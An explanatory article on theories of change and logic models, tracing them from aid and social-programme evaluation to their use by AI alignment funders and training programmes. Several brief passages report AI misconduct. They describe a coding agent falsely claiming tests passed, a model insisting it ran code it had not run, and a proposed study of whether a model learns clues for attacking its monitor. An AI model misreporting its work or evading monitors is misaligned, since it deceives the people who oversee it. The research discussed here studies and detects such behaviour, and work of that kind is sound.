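# Theories of Change and Logic Models for Alignment Research

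## What theories of change and logic models are, and where they came from

A theory of change is an account of how and why an activity should lead to a result, including the assumptions behind that expectation. A logic model is a one-page chart that runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact, often without the reasons for each step. Both come from evaluating social programmes and managing foreign aid, where people had to justify spending on work whose benefits came late and went to others. Funders, training programmes and research groups in AI alignment now use them for much the same reason.

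Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Very little of it makes anyone safer on its own, so a claim that a piece of alignment research will do good is mostly a claim about what other people will do with it. A small number of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. A new test for deception lowers the chance of harm only if one of those companies runs it on a model that matters, believes the result and changes its plans. Even a researcher inside such a company has to persuade the team that trains the models. Regulators and outside evaluators may help put the work to use, but they also decide for themselves whether to act on it.

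### The basic terms

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from the example of a small programme. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss described one that trains disadvantaged young people for work, with the goal of getting them into the workforce and so preventing crime, drug use and dependence on welfare.

Inputs are the resources the programme uses, here trainers' time, rooms that trainees can reach, and money for stipends and perhaps child care. Activities are what the staff do with those inputs, in this case teaching a trade and "job-readiness" (dressing appropriately, turning up on time and getting along with supervisors). An output is what the project itself produces, here young people who have finished the course and learned the skills. An outcome is a change in what other people or organisations do, such as graduates applying for jobs and employers hiring them.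 Impact is the final result, which here is young people who stay in work and earn regularly, and less crime and dependency than there would otherwise have been.

The line between outputs and outcomes deserves the most attention, because the project doesn't directly control anything past it. Trainers can make sure the courses run, but they can't hire the people who take them.

A link is one causal step, stated as a claim that can be true or false, such as "young people who have learned the skills will look for jobs" or "employers will hire them". A pathway is the full sequence of links from the project to its intended impact. An assumption is a condition that a link needs but the project does not bring about, such as the existence of decently paid jobs in the trades being taught. Weiss used the word more widely and called every step an assumption. Her list for this modest programme has fifteen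 "micro-steps", from news of the training reaching its audience to the young people remaining on the job. She pointed out that many of these steps fail in practice. Trainees drop out or attend erratically, the promised jobs do not materialise, or people get jobs and soon leave them.

The whole pathway rests on the sponsors' belief that young people are out of work mainly because they lack skills and work habits. Weiss offered rival explanations: too few entry-level jobs with prospects, no transport, no child care, and illegal work that pays better for less effort. If the main cause is a shortage of jobs, the staff could carry out every early step perfectly and total employment would hardly change. Weiss noted elsewhere in the same essay that the people a programme has helped may then displace other applicants for the jobs that exist.

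That raises the question of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project. According to Weiss, job training at its best raises employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent compared with non-participants. Policy circles hailed a San Diego welfare-to-work programme as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs. Some of this difference had faded by a five-year follow-up. A count of all participants with jobs would have looked far more impressive, because it would have included those who would have found work anyway.

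### The logframe

In 1969 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) commissioned consultants to analyse how it evaluated its aid projects. The result was the logical framework, or logframe, a matrix of objectives, indicators, sources of evidence and assumptions. *The Logical Framework* (1979), a manager's guide from the consultants' firm, Practical Concepts Incorporated, names Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner as the logframe's principal architects and lists the three management problems they set out to fix.

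The first problem was vague planning. Projects had several objectives with no clear tie to their activities, so nobody could say what a successful project would look like. The second was unclear responsibility. Managers had to justify a project by its ultimate benefits but did not want to answer for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control, so they ended up accepting responsibility for no results at all. The third was evaluation without agreed targets. Evaluators judged projects by their own ideas of what was good, and people argued over the findings instead of using them to improve projects.

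Rosenberg and Posner drew on the management of early satellite launches and of the Polaris submarine programme. Their matrix fits on a page and has four rows and four columns. The firm's guide fills it in for a project to help small rice farmers, which looks like this in shortened form:

| | Narrative summary | Objectively verifiable indicators | Means of verification | Important assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
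| **Goal** | Small farmers' income rises in the region | Average income of small farmers goes from 70 to 110 baht a year | Sales, price and tax figures | Inflation stays under 12% a year |
| **Purpose** | Small farmers grow more rice | 30,000 farmers raise yields by 50% in two years, with no loss of quality | Harvest records, surveys | The price of rice holds; the market absorbs the extra crop |
| **Outputs** | Seed and fertiliser distribution, trained farmers, a working credit system | 10 distribution centres; 35,000 farmers trained; loans to 25,000 farmers | Project records, spot checks | Ten inches of rain fall between May and October; farmers do not switch to soya |
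| **Inputs** | Build stores, recruit farmers, hire a credit specialist | Money and months of staff time | Managers' records | Farmers are willing to try new methods |

The bottom row holds both inputs and activities. "Purpose" corresponds roughly to outcome and "goal" to impact. In the full rice matrix, the share of trained farmers who use the new techniques is an output indicator, even though it describes what other people do.

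A reader starts at the bottom of the matrix and works up. Each row supplies an "if", the last column supplies the "and if", and the row above is the "then". If the project distributes seed, trains the farmers and sets up credit, and if the rain comes and the farmers do not switch to soya, then rice production will rise. If production rises, and if the price holds and the market takes the extra crop, then incomes will rise. The results and assumptions at each level must together be sufficient for the next level. USAID's *The Logical Framework Modifications Based on Experience*, a handbook from about 1973, includes a variant of the matrix that shifts the assumptions half a row, so that each one sits between two levels, on the grounds that an assumption affects the link and not the target. According to the handbook, a link must also be proportional as well as causal, since better yields on a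 few fields will do little for a country's exports.

Once an assumption is written down, somebody can check it. The firm's guide uses rainfall as an example. If climate records show that June and July were too dry in eight of the last twenty years, the planners can add irrigation to the project or get another project to build it. If neither is possible, they can lower the target, or cancel the project and spend the money elsewhere. All of these changes cost much less before planting than after.

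To define what a manager is responsible for, the consultants drew a line between a project's outputs and its purpose. Everything below the line is the manager's "manageable interest", and a manager who fails to deliver the outputs has to show why. Above the line, the manager only has to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose. *Project Design & Evaluation Concepts*, a set of seminar materials from the same firm, Practical Concepts Incorporated, compares the manager above the line to a scientist, who is responsible for the quality of the analysis but not for the result of the experiment. USAID's *Evaluation Handbook* (1974) makes the same division, calling the step from inputs to outputs manageable and the two higher steps hypotheses. It compares the project officer to the person in charge of an Apollo launch, who could not order the navy to send ships to pick up the astronauts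 but needed to be sure someone had arranged it. An alignment team is in a similar position with a frontier developer.

Evaluators therefore have to measure the purpose separately from the outputs. Otherwise they assume that the outputs achieved the purpose, which is what they are meant to test. A finished school with trained teachers, for example, does not show that education has improved. The purpose also must not simply restate the outputs. Practical Concepts Incorporated gives an example of this mistake, in which the outputs are farmers using fertiliser, high-yield seed and pesticides, and the purpose is that farmers use modern methods. The "if-then" link between them is true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

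USAID applied the logframe in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971, Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to use it worldwide, and other donors took it up later, with a mixed record. USAID acknowledged early on that the logframe sets out objectives but does not describe the processes that turn means into ends. The rice matrix, for example, has a row for trained farmers and a row for bigger harvests, but it mostly leaves out how the training leads to the bigger harvests.

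### Weiss and the unstated theory

Meanwhile, a separate group, academic evaluators of American social programmes, had started from that gap. Weiss told their history in a 1997 chapter, which Patricia Rogers reprinted with a commentary in *Theory-Based Evaluation* (2007). Their central idea was that evaluators should build a study around the programme's theory. The earliest discussion of it that Weiss could find was in her own 1972 textbook, *Evaluation Research*.

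The textbook had a diagram of a programme in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve the pupils' reading. It showed several routes by which a visit could raise reading scores. Teachers may come to understand the home culture and teach in terms the pupils can follow. Parents may learn what the school expects and give more support with homework and attendance. Or the visit may reveal a health or emotional problem, and the child gets help with it. Weiss urged evaluators to collect data on each of these links, so that they could tell which route led to an improvement in reading or, if there was none, at which link each route broke down.

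For some years hardly anyone did this. In Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, Weiss recalled that evaluators "went about their business in accustomed ways". Joseph Wholey, another evaluator, worked on a related problem. He wanted analysts to check, before any formal study began, whether the reasoning from a programme's inputs to its desired outcomes made sense. His 1979 book is usually cited for the first use of the term "logic model", according to University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models*.

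Chen and Rossi (1983) made a sharper case for theory in *Evaluating With Sense*. They criticised "black box" experiments, which compare participants with a control group to find out whether a programme had an effect but not how. They wanted to keep experiments, and argued that a theoretical model makes randomised ones more powerful and makes up for some of the defects of designs without random assignment. They also wanted models of how staff carry out a programme, because they thought programmes often failed at that stage. They believed the theory should come from social science, and that a series of plausible steps put together by staff was not enough.

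The phrase "theory of change" spread from the Roundtable on Community Change at the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. In the early 1990s foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", each of which worked on schooling, health, housing and jobs together in a single poor neighbourhood. Nobody knew how to evaluate them, because random assignment was impossible, each neighbourhood did something different, and many other things affect a city's unemployment rate. Weiss sat on the Roundtable's evaluation committee. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* credits her with popularising the term through the essay that contains the job-training example, published in the Roundtable's 1995 book.

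Weiss argued that complex programmes are hard to evaluate largely because their designers leave their theories unstated. If nobody has said what should have changed by the second year, an evaluator who arrives then has nothing to check and must wait for a distant result that many other things also affect. She gave several reasons why theories go unstated. Practitioners mostly rely on training, experience and common sense, and many dislike having to analyse their work. Colleagues may also hold different theories without knowing it. She imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to show that they know their numbers and colours before anyone praises them. The two could cancel out each other's efforts for years. Stating a theory is also politically risky, because it gives critics something to attack.

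To show what stating a theory involves, Weiss read the initiatives' own documents and wrote down what their sponsors would have to believe. One belief was that about half a million dollars a year would make a significant difference to a community, though the War on Poverty had spent far more at its height. Another was that separate public services would coordinate at neighbourhood level, which every study she knew of had found extraordinarily difficult. A third was that helping adults also helps their children, but she could imagine a mother who gets a job and leaves her children with a neglectful relative. Weiss didn't need a new evaluation to find these weaknesses, and some were clear once the beliefs were written down and compared with past research.

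Weiss also advised evaluators to spend their effort on the doubtful links in a theory and leave alone those that already have firm evidence. Evaluators of a programme to help people stop smoking, for example, check whether people stop, but do not prove again that stopping is good for them. Evaluators also need not settle on one theory too soon. Counselling may help a young woman because it gives her insight, because the counsellor is a role model, because she learns something practical about jobs or money, or because the counsellor refers her to someone else. Weiss recommended following several such routes and abandoning one only when the evidence shows that its effects have petered out.

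Connell and Kubisch's sequel for the same field, *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, proposed three tests of a good theory of change. It should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense suggest the activities would lead to the outcomes; doable with the money, people and institutions at hand; and testable, meaning specific enough for an evaluator to track. In their experience, people easily agree on the distant outcomes, which are too broad to offend anyone, and can describe their first activities well enough, but cannot fill in the steps between. When asked what they would be doing in the fifth year, people typically answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

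### Implementation theory and programme theory

In 1967 Edward Suchman, a writer on evaluation, distinguished two ways a programme can fail. Either the staff don't carry out the planned activities, or they do and the activities don't have the expected effect. Weiss's 1997 chapter turned this into a distinction between two kinds of theory. Implementation theory concerns how the staff carry out the programme, and it assumes that the results will come if they do so well enough and stick to the plan. Programme theory (Weiss wrote "programmatic theory") concerns the mechanism that operates between the delivery of a service and the result.

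She used "mechanism" to mean people's responses to a programme's activities, not the activities themselves. Suppose pregnancies fall after a contraceptive counselling programme opens. The counselling is the activity, and the mechanism might be that women learned something new, or that the mere existence of the service weakened a taboo against family planning or gave women more confidence in their relationships. Anyone who wants to copy the programme needs to know which, because a good leaflet might work nearly as well if women mainly lacked knowledge, but probably would not if the obstacle was the taboo.

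One evaluation that Weiss collected shows both kinds of failure in a programme meant to involve parents in keeping adolescents off drugs. Parents were hard to engage, which is a failure of implementation. Better recruitment would have solved that problem but not the failure of the mechanism, because even the parents who came did not believe that their children's friends used drugs, and so did not keep an eye on those friendships.

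Many evaluations that claim to rest on theory only look at implementation. Weiss's example was a study of a school programme to prevent heart disease. The evaluators recorded how much of the course teachers taught and how far they altered it, and related this to what the children knew about food and intended to eat. Weiss thought this was an excellent use of the data, but the programme's stated theory was that changes in psychosocial factors would lead to changes in behaviour, and the published analysis did not examine whether those factors had changed.

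The same gap can occur in alignment work. A team can succeed at implementation by building its tool, releasing it and running well-attended workshops, yet the mechanism can still fail if nobody at a developer learns anything from the tool that changes a decision. Weiss reserved the term "theories of change" for evaluations that examine both implementation and mechanism.

### What separates a logic model from a theory of change

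Writers have never used these terms consistently. In 1997, Weiss thought logic models and programme theories were much the same thing, provided the word "theory" did not overwhelm people. Killion (2017), in *Assessing Impact*, describes a logic model as a flowchart that expands on a programme's theory of change. The Center for Theory of Change complains that some organisations call a logframe a theory of change.

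In practice, a theory of change differs from a logic model by explaining the arrows between the boxes. The common logic model, as Rogers describes it, is a row of about five boxes joined by unlabelled arrows. She considers this a good start, especially for organisations used to thinking about their activities and not about results, but it leaves out both the mechanisms and the alternative routes. For example, the Auditor General of Canada published a chart in 1981 for an employment training programme much like Weiss's. Training courses lead to persons trained, then to the development of skills, then to greater employability, and so on up to economic growth. The chart also has a box for an unintended effect, a wage subsidy. An auditor could use it to check whether each thing happened. If skills improved but unemployment stayed the same, the auditor could see which result was missing, but not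 why. A theory of change would also state the assumptions behind the arrow, such as that employers have vacancies in these trades and turn these applicants away because they lack skills. An evaluator could then check whether those assumptions were true.

In an example Rogers recommends, security cameras in car parks might reduce car theft because the police use the footage to catch thieves, or because thieves notice the cameras and go elsewhere. A diagram of either explanation could have the same two boxes, cameras and fewer thefts. But the first works only if someone watches the footage and acts on it, and the second only if the cameras are easy to see.

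A five-box chart for an alignment project is quick to draw. A grant pays two researchers, they run experiments, they publish a method for detecting deception in AI models, a frontier developer adopts it, and the chance of serious harm falls. This is a complete logic model but only the start of a theory of change, which would also need to explain why the developer would want the method and what it would do if the method flagged a model due for release.

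## Deciding what the map is for: how alignment funders and programmes use them

People in alignment draw theories of change to choose a project, apply for money, compare proposals, and evaluate the work afterwards. A map that suits one of these purposes can be close to useless for another. We can return to the example of the two researchers who want to build a method for detecting deception in AI models.

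While researchers are still choosing a project, nobody else has to see their map. It can be a page of rough notes, as long as it marks the doubtful links and sketches at least one other project they could do with the same year. They are mainly looking for a reason to drop the project. A useful test here comes from Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026: would any of the most plausible results have concrete implications for strategy or policy? If no developer would delay a release because of the detector, and nobody would act differently if the detector failed, the researchers have learned in an afternoon that they should probably study something else.

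The reviewer of an application doesn't know the team and has many other applications to read, so the map has to be short and end at something the funder wants. Applying for money also gives researchers a new reason to leave out weaknesses. If they write that no developer has shown any interest in a detector, they may lose the grant to a team that omits the same fact. Weiss warned that a stated theory gives critics something to attack, and here the critics decide on the grant. Unless the funder rewards candour, the map in an application is a poorer guide to a team's doubts than the notes the team made for itself.

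To compare proposals, a funder needs maps that end at the same outcome and go into similar detail. A proposal whose map stops at "a developer adopts the method" looks more likely to succeed than one whose map continues to "the developer cancels a dangerous release", but only because it leaves out the hardest step. The funder also has to consider the proposals together, since a fourth deception detector probably adds less than the first, however good its own pathway looks.

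When MATS, a programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, chose mentors for the winter of 2023–24, its staff asked how much each research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk and what the mentor would do without MATS. They also asked how the choice would shape the field as a whole, because they wanted a range of agendas that could still succeed as a whole if some failed. Afterwards they decided that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do, had taken up too much of the programme, an imbalance they could not have seen from any one mentor's theory of change. They planned to move places to evaluations, oversight and control (ways of keeping an AI system safe even if it is working against its developers).

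Evaluation needs details that would clutter an application. "Frontier developers adopt the method" is too vague to fail, because almost any contact with a developer could later count as adoption. "By the end of 2027, one frontier developer runs the detector on a model before release and reports the result" can turn out to be false. The researchers have to write down such a prediction before they know the outcome, and keep the original version.

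### What Coefficient Giving asked applicants for

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its call for AI governance proposals covered six areas, including technical tools for governing AI, policies for frontier companies, law and international agreements. It listed six criteria for judging applications, with theory of change first, followed by track record, strategic judgment, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale.

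Under theory of change, staff asked whether the project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the activities the money would pay for. The second question is easy to overlook. For example, an applicant could argue persuasively that governments need independent tests of AI models, then request money for a conference.

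Applicants began with an expression of interest, which Coefficient Giving suggested should take no more than an hour. At this stage staff looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. Applicants who passed wrote a full proposal, which the funder expected to take two to six hours. If that also went well, they talked to a grant investigator and could revise the plan during the process. So the theory of change counted most at the first stage, when it was shortest and nobody had yet questioned the applicant about it.

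The criterion on project risks gives applicants some reason to be candid. Staff wanted applicants to describe the significant ways a project could fail or do harm, giving each attention in proportion to its size and likelihood. They did not want a list of every conceivable risk or require a project to be free of risk. The detector team could therefore benefit from admitting that no developer has asked for a detector, especially if it had a plan for finding one that would. A pre-mortem is one way to find such risks before filling in the form.

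For research projects, the funder also liked to see a specific audience for the final product, and often a place to publish it. It wanted to know which questions the applicant hoped to answer, how firm the answers would be, and which related questions the project would not address. Naming the audience forces an applicant to think about at least one outcome, because someone has to read the work and act on it.

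Coefficient Giving expected the training and mentorship programmes it supported to have a solid track record, a compelling case that the project would help reduce catastrophic risk from AI, or both. On that wording, a programme with a strong enough record could qualify with a weaker theory of change. The funder set a higher bar for organisations that wanted unrestricted money, and expected their plans to stay close to what had already worked for them.

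There is no public evidence that a theory of change decided any particular grant. The criteria show what staff looked for, but staff weighed them together, and strong teams tend to write strong maps. The funder also did not plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest, so most applicants it rejected at that stage would not have learned whether their map was the problem.

When it closed the call, Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more time finding and filling important gaps themselves. That shifts much of the work of drawing the map from applicants to the funder, which had already tried something similar for technical research.

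### When the funder draws the map

In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months and described two scenarios that worried it. In the nearer one, AI agents can do most of what knowledge workers do today, and some have accidentally developed goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the later one, AI systems have sped up AI research until their abilities far exceed human ones. Many current safety techniques would then probably fail, because they rely on the AI being unable to outwit the people who check it.

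Open Philanthropy picked 21 research areas with these scenarios in mind and with help from technical advisers. It marked eight as favourites and set a higher bar for three. Applicants first sent in 300 words, and Open Philanthropy told them only that it "may ask" them to connect their proposal to the scenarios.

This changes what an applicant has to argue. The area closest to the deception detector is "activation monitoring", in which researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to catch it doing something subtly harmful. The funder had already decided that this was worth studying, so the detector team would mostly have to show that it could build good probes and test them properly, which are the lower links of its pathway. This division resembles the one that the logframe's inventors drew between outputs and purpose, with the team answering for the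 outputs and the funder taking on most of the hypotheses above them. It leaves less to argue for researchers who are new to AI safety, whom the funder encouraged to apply. Proposals also become easier to compare when everyone in an area is working towards the same result.

The disadvantage is that if the funder has misjudged the danger or picked the wrong areas, most of its grants will share the error. Applicants who draw their own maps will draw many bad ones, but they will be wrong in different ways. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, that it was not an objective ranking, and that its priorities would probably change. It gave priority to work on the list but expected to fund some work outside it.

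The funder set a higher bar for three areas, including conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and on which research approaches are most promising. It called such questions extremely hard to reason about well, so a high bar may have been sensible, but it also left less money for the kind of work most likely to reveal a mistake in the list.

Its two scenarios also don't explain how a frontier developer would come to use the kinds of technique they suggest might reduce the danger. A detector team that relied on the funder for the upper part of its pathway might find that nobody had worked this part out. The team would still need to ask a developer what a probe would have to do before the developer would run it. There is also no public evidence that staff turned down a technically strong proposal because it did not connect to either scenario.

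### The MATS research plan

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS made a theory of change compulsory. Each of its 63 participants, whom it calls scholars, had to hand in a research plan halfway through the ten-week main phase. The plan had to include a threat model, meaning an account of how AI might cause harm, then a theory of change for dealing with that threat, and then a project to put the theory into practice. Ten former scholars graded the plans, with these results:

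| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 |

By the halfway point, most scholars had already spent weeks on a project their mentor had helped shape. The plan came rather late to help them choose a project, though they could still use it to change direction, and it was more useful for what came next.

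MATS used the grades to give scholars feedback, to measure its own success, and occasionally to help decide who could stay for a four-month extension. Those decisions also depended on the mentor's endorsement and on whether the scholar had found outside funding. MATS accepted 72 percent of the 50 scholars who applied. There is no public evidence that a grade changed the outcome of any application.

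The plans were more obviously useful in grant applications. MATS designed them around the application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on AI safety, and many scholars reused parts of their plans in it. Of the 42 who applied to the fund for the extension, 30 received grants. At the start of the programme, 69 percent of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 percent felt confident or very confident. A good plan might win a scholar a grant, and the grant then counted in favour of admission.

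It's hard to say how much of this came from better reasoning about impact. One of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop on how it makes decisions, so scholars also learned what the fund was looking for. MATS also had no comparison group to show how many of the 30 would have got the money if they hadn't been required to write a plan.

Scholars also rated their own skills out of ten at the start and end of the programme. Their average rating for theory of change rose by 1.25 points, the smallest of the four gains MATS measured. Breadth of knowledge rose by 1.93, technical depth by 1.53, and research taste (judgment about which questions to pursue and when to give up on them) by 1.35. Some scholars rated themselves lower at the end, perhaps because they had learned how much they had been missing. These ratings don't measure whether scholars went on to choose better projects.

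By the summer of 2026, MATS was testing many applicants' judgment before admitting them. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of that summer's applications, describes an exercise in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Each research group could choose whether to use it, and about 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who reached the third stage for empirical research took it. Assessing someone else's idea is probably harder to rehearse than writing up one's own, but applicants could still use AI, and one possible result was a label for those who had cheated with AI tools.

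### How reliably people judge proposals

Graders and grantmakers can use these maps well only if they can tell good proposals from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often experienced AI safety researchers agree on which proposals are good.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. The work started from real proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the AI-written proposals was to test whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays in its responses, that would help it attack the system. The results would show which clues were worth hiding. Each proposal was about 200 to 250 words, so readers got at most a line or two on its theory of change.

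Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them assigned to each question. Each researcher then discussed the proposals with one of the others and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

Before the discussions, when researchers had a preference between two proposals, they agreed on which was better 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68 percent, only for judgments that a researcher had discussed and then reported strong confidence in. When the two scores in such a judgment also differed by at least two points, agreement reached 83 percent, but there were fewer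 than 20 of these comparisons.

Baig and colleagues report human performance of 77 percent, which is higher than most of these figures. It applies to the 92 pairs of proposals in their finished benchmark, and they kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence and saw a gap of at least two points. That filter makes sense for a test of AI models, which needs questions with fairly clear answers. But it leaves out a funder's difficult cases, the close calls near the point where the money runs out, so the result doesn't mean that experts would agree on 77 percent of grant decisions.

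Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 percent of cases they disagreed about the facts they expected, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21 percent they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17 percent one of them had misread the proposal, in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 percent both found the text confusing.

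Clearer writing might prevent some of the misreadings. A theory of change that states its assumptions could also help with the disagreements about facts, because two readers could see that they disagree about a particular link and look for evidence about it. It would help much less when readers disagree about how much novelty matters.

One commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Grant investigators read longer documents and talk to the applicants, so they may well agree more often, but alignment funders don't seem to have published comparable figures. Agreement also wouldn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which ones were useful, and ten researchers from two organisations could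 share the same blind spots.

AI models did worse than the researchers. The best one, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 reached 69 percent when the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. A funder that gives a model its call for proposals and asks for a ranking could have the same problem and favour applications that repeat the call's language. Some models' estimates also changed by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals.

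Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so it is hard to tell which models judge proposals better.

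## Drawing the pathway backwards from safer deployed systems

Readers can argue about a link in a theory of change only if it is written down, and most first attempts leave out nearly all the links. Suppose a small team outside any frontier developer has an idea for a training method that would make AI models honestly report when they break rules. For example, a model that skipped a step required by its instructions would admit this when asked. The team's first theory of change is "do research, publish, AI is safer".

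In this version, only the team does anything. In a 2023 guide for charities and their funders, Aidan Alexander of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains people to start charities, criticised a very similar map, in which a group reads the literature, picks out useful insights and publishes them. A group could follow it for years, produce widely cited papers and help no one. Alexander compared it with a better map from a young research charity, which also included talks with key organisations, then money moved, new projects and hires, and finally happier lives. Alexander thought even this map skipped too many steps, because an organisation that receives evidence still has to understand it, value it and use it. The honesty team's map leaves out the same steps and several more.

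In *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, Effective Thesis revises a map of this kind for an AI safety thesis. In the first version, the student studies mechanistic interpretability because AI safety is important. In the second, the student works with a named company to influence its internal rules for deploying models, and the thesis compares safety protocols and no longer involves interpretability. Effective Thesis doesn't comment on the change of topic, but it's a natural result of starting from somebody's decision. A team that draws its map honestly may end up with a different project from the one it had in mind.

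### From the harm back to the project

The usual remedy is backward mapping, also called backchaining, in which planners start with the result they want and work back to what they should do. In the Center for Theory of Change's *How Does Theory of Change Work?*, planners choose activities only in the fourth of six stages, after they have identified their goals, the preconditions for reaching them and their assumptions about the context. Charity Entrepreneurship recommends this order because it guards against confirmation bias. Starting with the goal makes people ask which activity has the best evidence, rather than look for evidence that an activity they have already chosen works.

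For an alignment project, the procedure goes like this:

1. State the harm that the project should help prevent.
2. Name the decision or behaviour that would have to be different.
3. Name the people who make that decision.
4. Ask what they would need in order to decide differently.
5. Ask the same question about each earlier step, until the answer is something the team can do.
6. Write every arrow as a claim that could be false.
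7. Add at least one rival route to the same result, and one way the work could do harm.

The honesty team needs a harm specific enough to trace to one decision, and "misaligned AI" is too broad. For example, an AI coding agent could skip security tests and report that they passed. Hospitals would then run the software until attackers got in through a hole the tests would have caught. Models already make false claims of this sort. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Qwen3.6-27B claimed to have run code it had not run, and stuck to the claim when the user asked about it.

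The pathway also has to target the harm itself, not a proxy for it. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that a programme aiming only for more vaccinations may choose a district with good clinics over one with a lot of disease. If the honesty team aimed only for more confessions, it could study whichever rules models most readily report breaking, even if breaking them hurts nobody.

Several decisions could prevent the attack on the hospitals. A hospital could refuse the software, or a regulator could require outside tests. The team focuses on the developer's decision whether to release the agent with permission to approve its own code, and wants the developer to delay the release or withhold that permission.

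"The developer" is still too vague, so the team has to find out who inside the company decides. Charity Entrepreneurship gives the example of writing "parents bring children to immunization camps" instead of "children are brought", because naming the parents makes a planner consider why they might stay at home. At the developer, the decision-makers might be a committee that approves releases. Its members have colleagues who want to meet a launch date, so they will probably need good reasons to delay.

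Some projects fail at this step because nobody is in a position to act on the research. In *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, a 2022 workshop for researchers, Michael Aird described someone who wanted to study how valuable it would be to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Aird thought the goal was probably out of reach, and asked whether the researcher had found anyone who could take major action on it and might change their mind. In Aird's example of a better approach, the researcher asks funders, policy people and other researchers which decisions they face and what they are unsure about before choosing a question. Before training anything, the honesty team could do the same by talking to a few people who have worked on model releases.

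Suppose those people say that the committee would need reports from the model it is about to release, and would need them before the release date. False alarms would have to be rare, and each report would need enough detail for an engineer to check it. To produce such reports, the developer's training staff must have used the method on that model, and nothing they did afterwards can have undone it. Before using the method, the training staff would want evidence from models like their own, including evidence that it doesn't make a model worse at its job. The team needs access to a frontier model to get that evidence, and it probably needs a convincing result on small open models to get access. It can produce that result with the money and people it has, so the project starts there.

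Working backwards has already changed the experiment. If the team had begun with the training method, it might have measured only how often models confess. It now knows that it must also measure false confessions and any loss of ability, because the committee and the training staff will ask about them.

The outcomes in the middle of the map usually take the longest. The Agile Initiative, an Oxford programme of fast environmental research for policymakers, reports in *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026) that research teams find outcomes the hardest part to put into words. In its own tool, teams fill in the outcomes last, after the outputs, then check that the planned outputs would lead to them. That order is easier for researchers who already have a project, but they may be reluctant to drop an output they have just described. According to the Center for Theory of Change's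 *Backwards Mapping and Connecting Outcomes*, groups usually revise their map many times, and the argument over what belongs in it is often the most valuable part for them.

### Writing each arrow as a claim

Read forwards, the repaired map has five links:

| Link | Claim | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The method works on small open models: they admit most of the rule-breaking they would otherwise deny, and rarely confess to things they did not do | The outside team |
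| 2 | The same holds on frontier models | The outside team, with access from a developer |
| 3 | A frontier developer adopts the method for a model it plans to release | The developer's training staff |
| 4 | The staff apply the method properly, and the model's honesty survives later training | The developer's training staff |
| 5 | The model's reports change a decision that would have caused harm | The committee that approves releases |

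The outside team controls only the first link. Charity Entrepreneurship would also object to the fourth, because it combines two things that can fail separately, like "government introduces and enforces regulation". Staff could apply the method perfectly, and its effect could still disappear a month later. The last link is counterfactual, so the reports prevented nothing if the committee would have delayed the release anyway or if the release would have been harmless.

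The Center for Theory of Change asks planners to explain why their preconditions are necessary and sufficient. To test for sufficiency, the team can assume all five claims are true and ask whether the hospitals could still be harmed. They could, if they bought their software from a different developer. So the team can promise only to lower the chance of this harm, by an amount that depends partly on how many developers adopt the method.

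Once the links are claims, the team can compare them with published results and, if it wants, give each a probability. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is relevant to the first link. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about what the model has done or will do. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check against the model's behaviour, then tested how well it picked out transcripts in which the model had, for example, lied, flattered the user or cheated on a coding task. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad transcript above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.864 for an existing kind of honesty training and 0.776 for simply asking the model.

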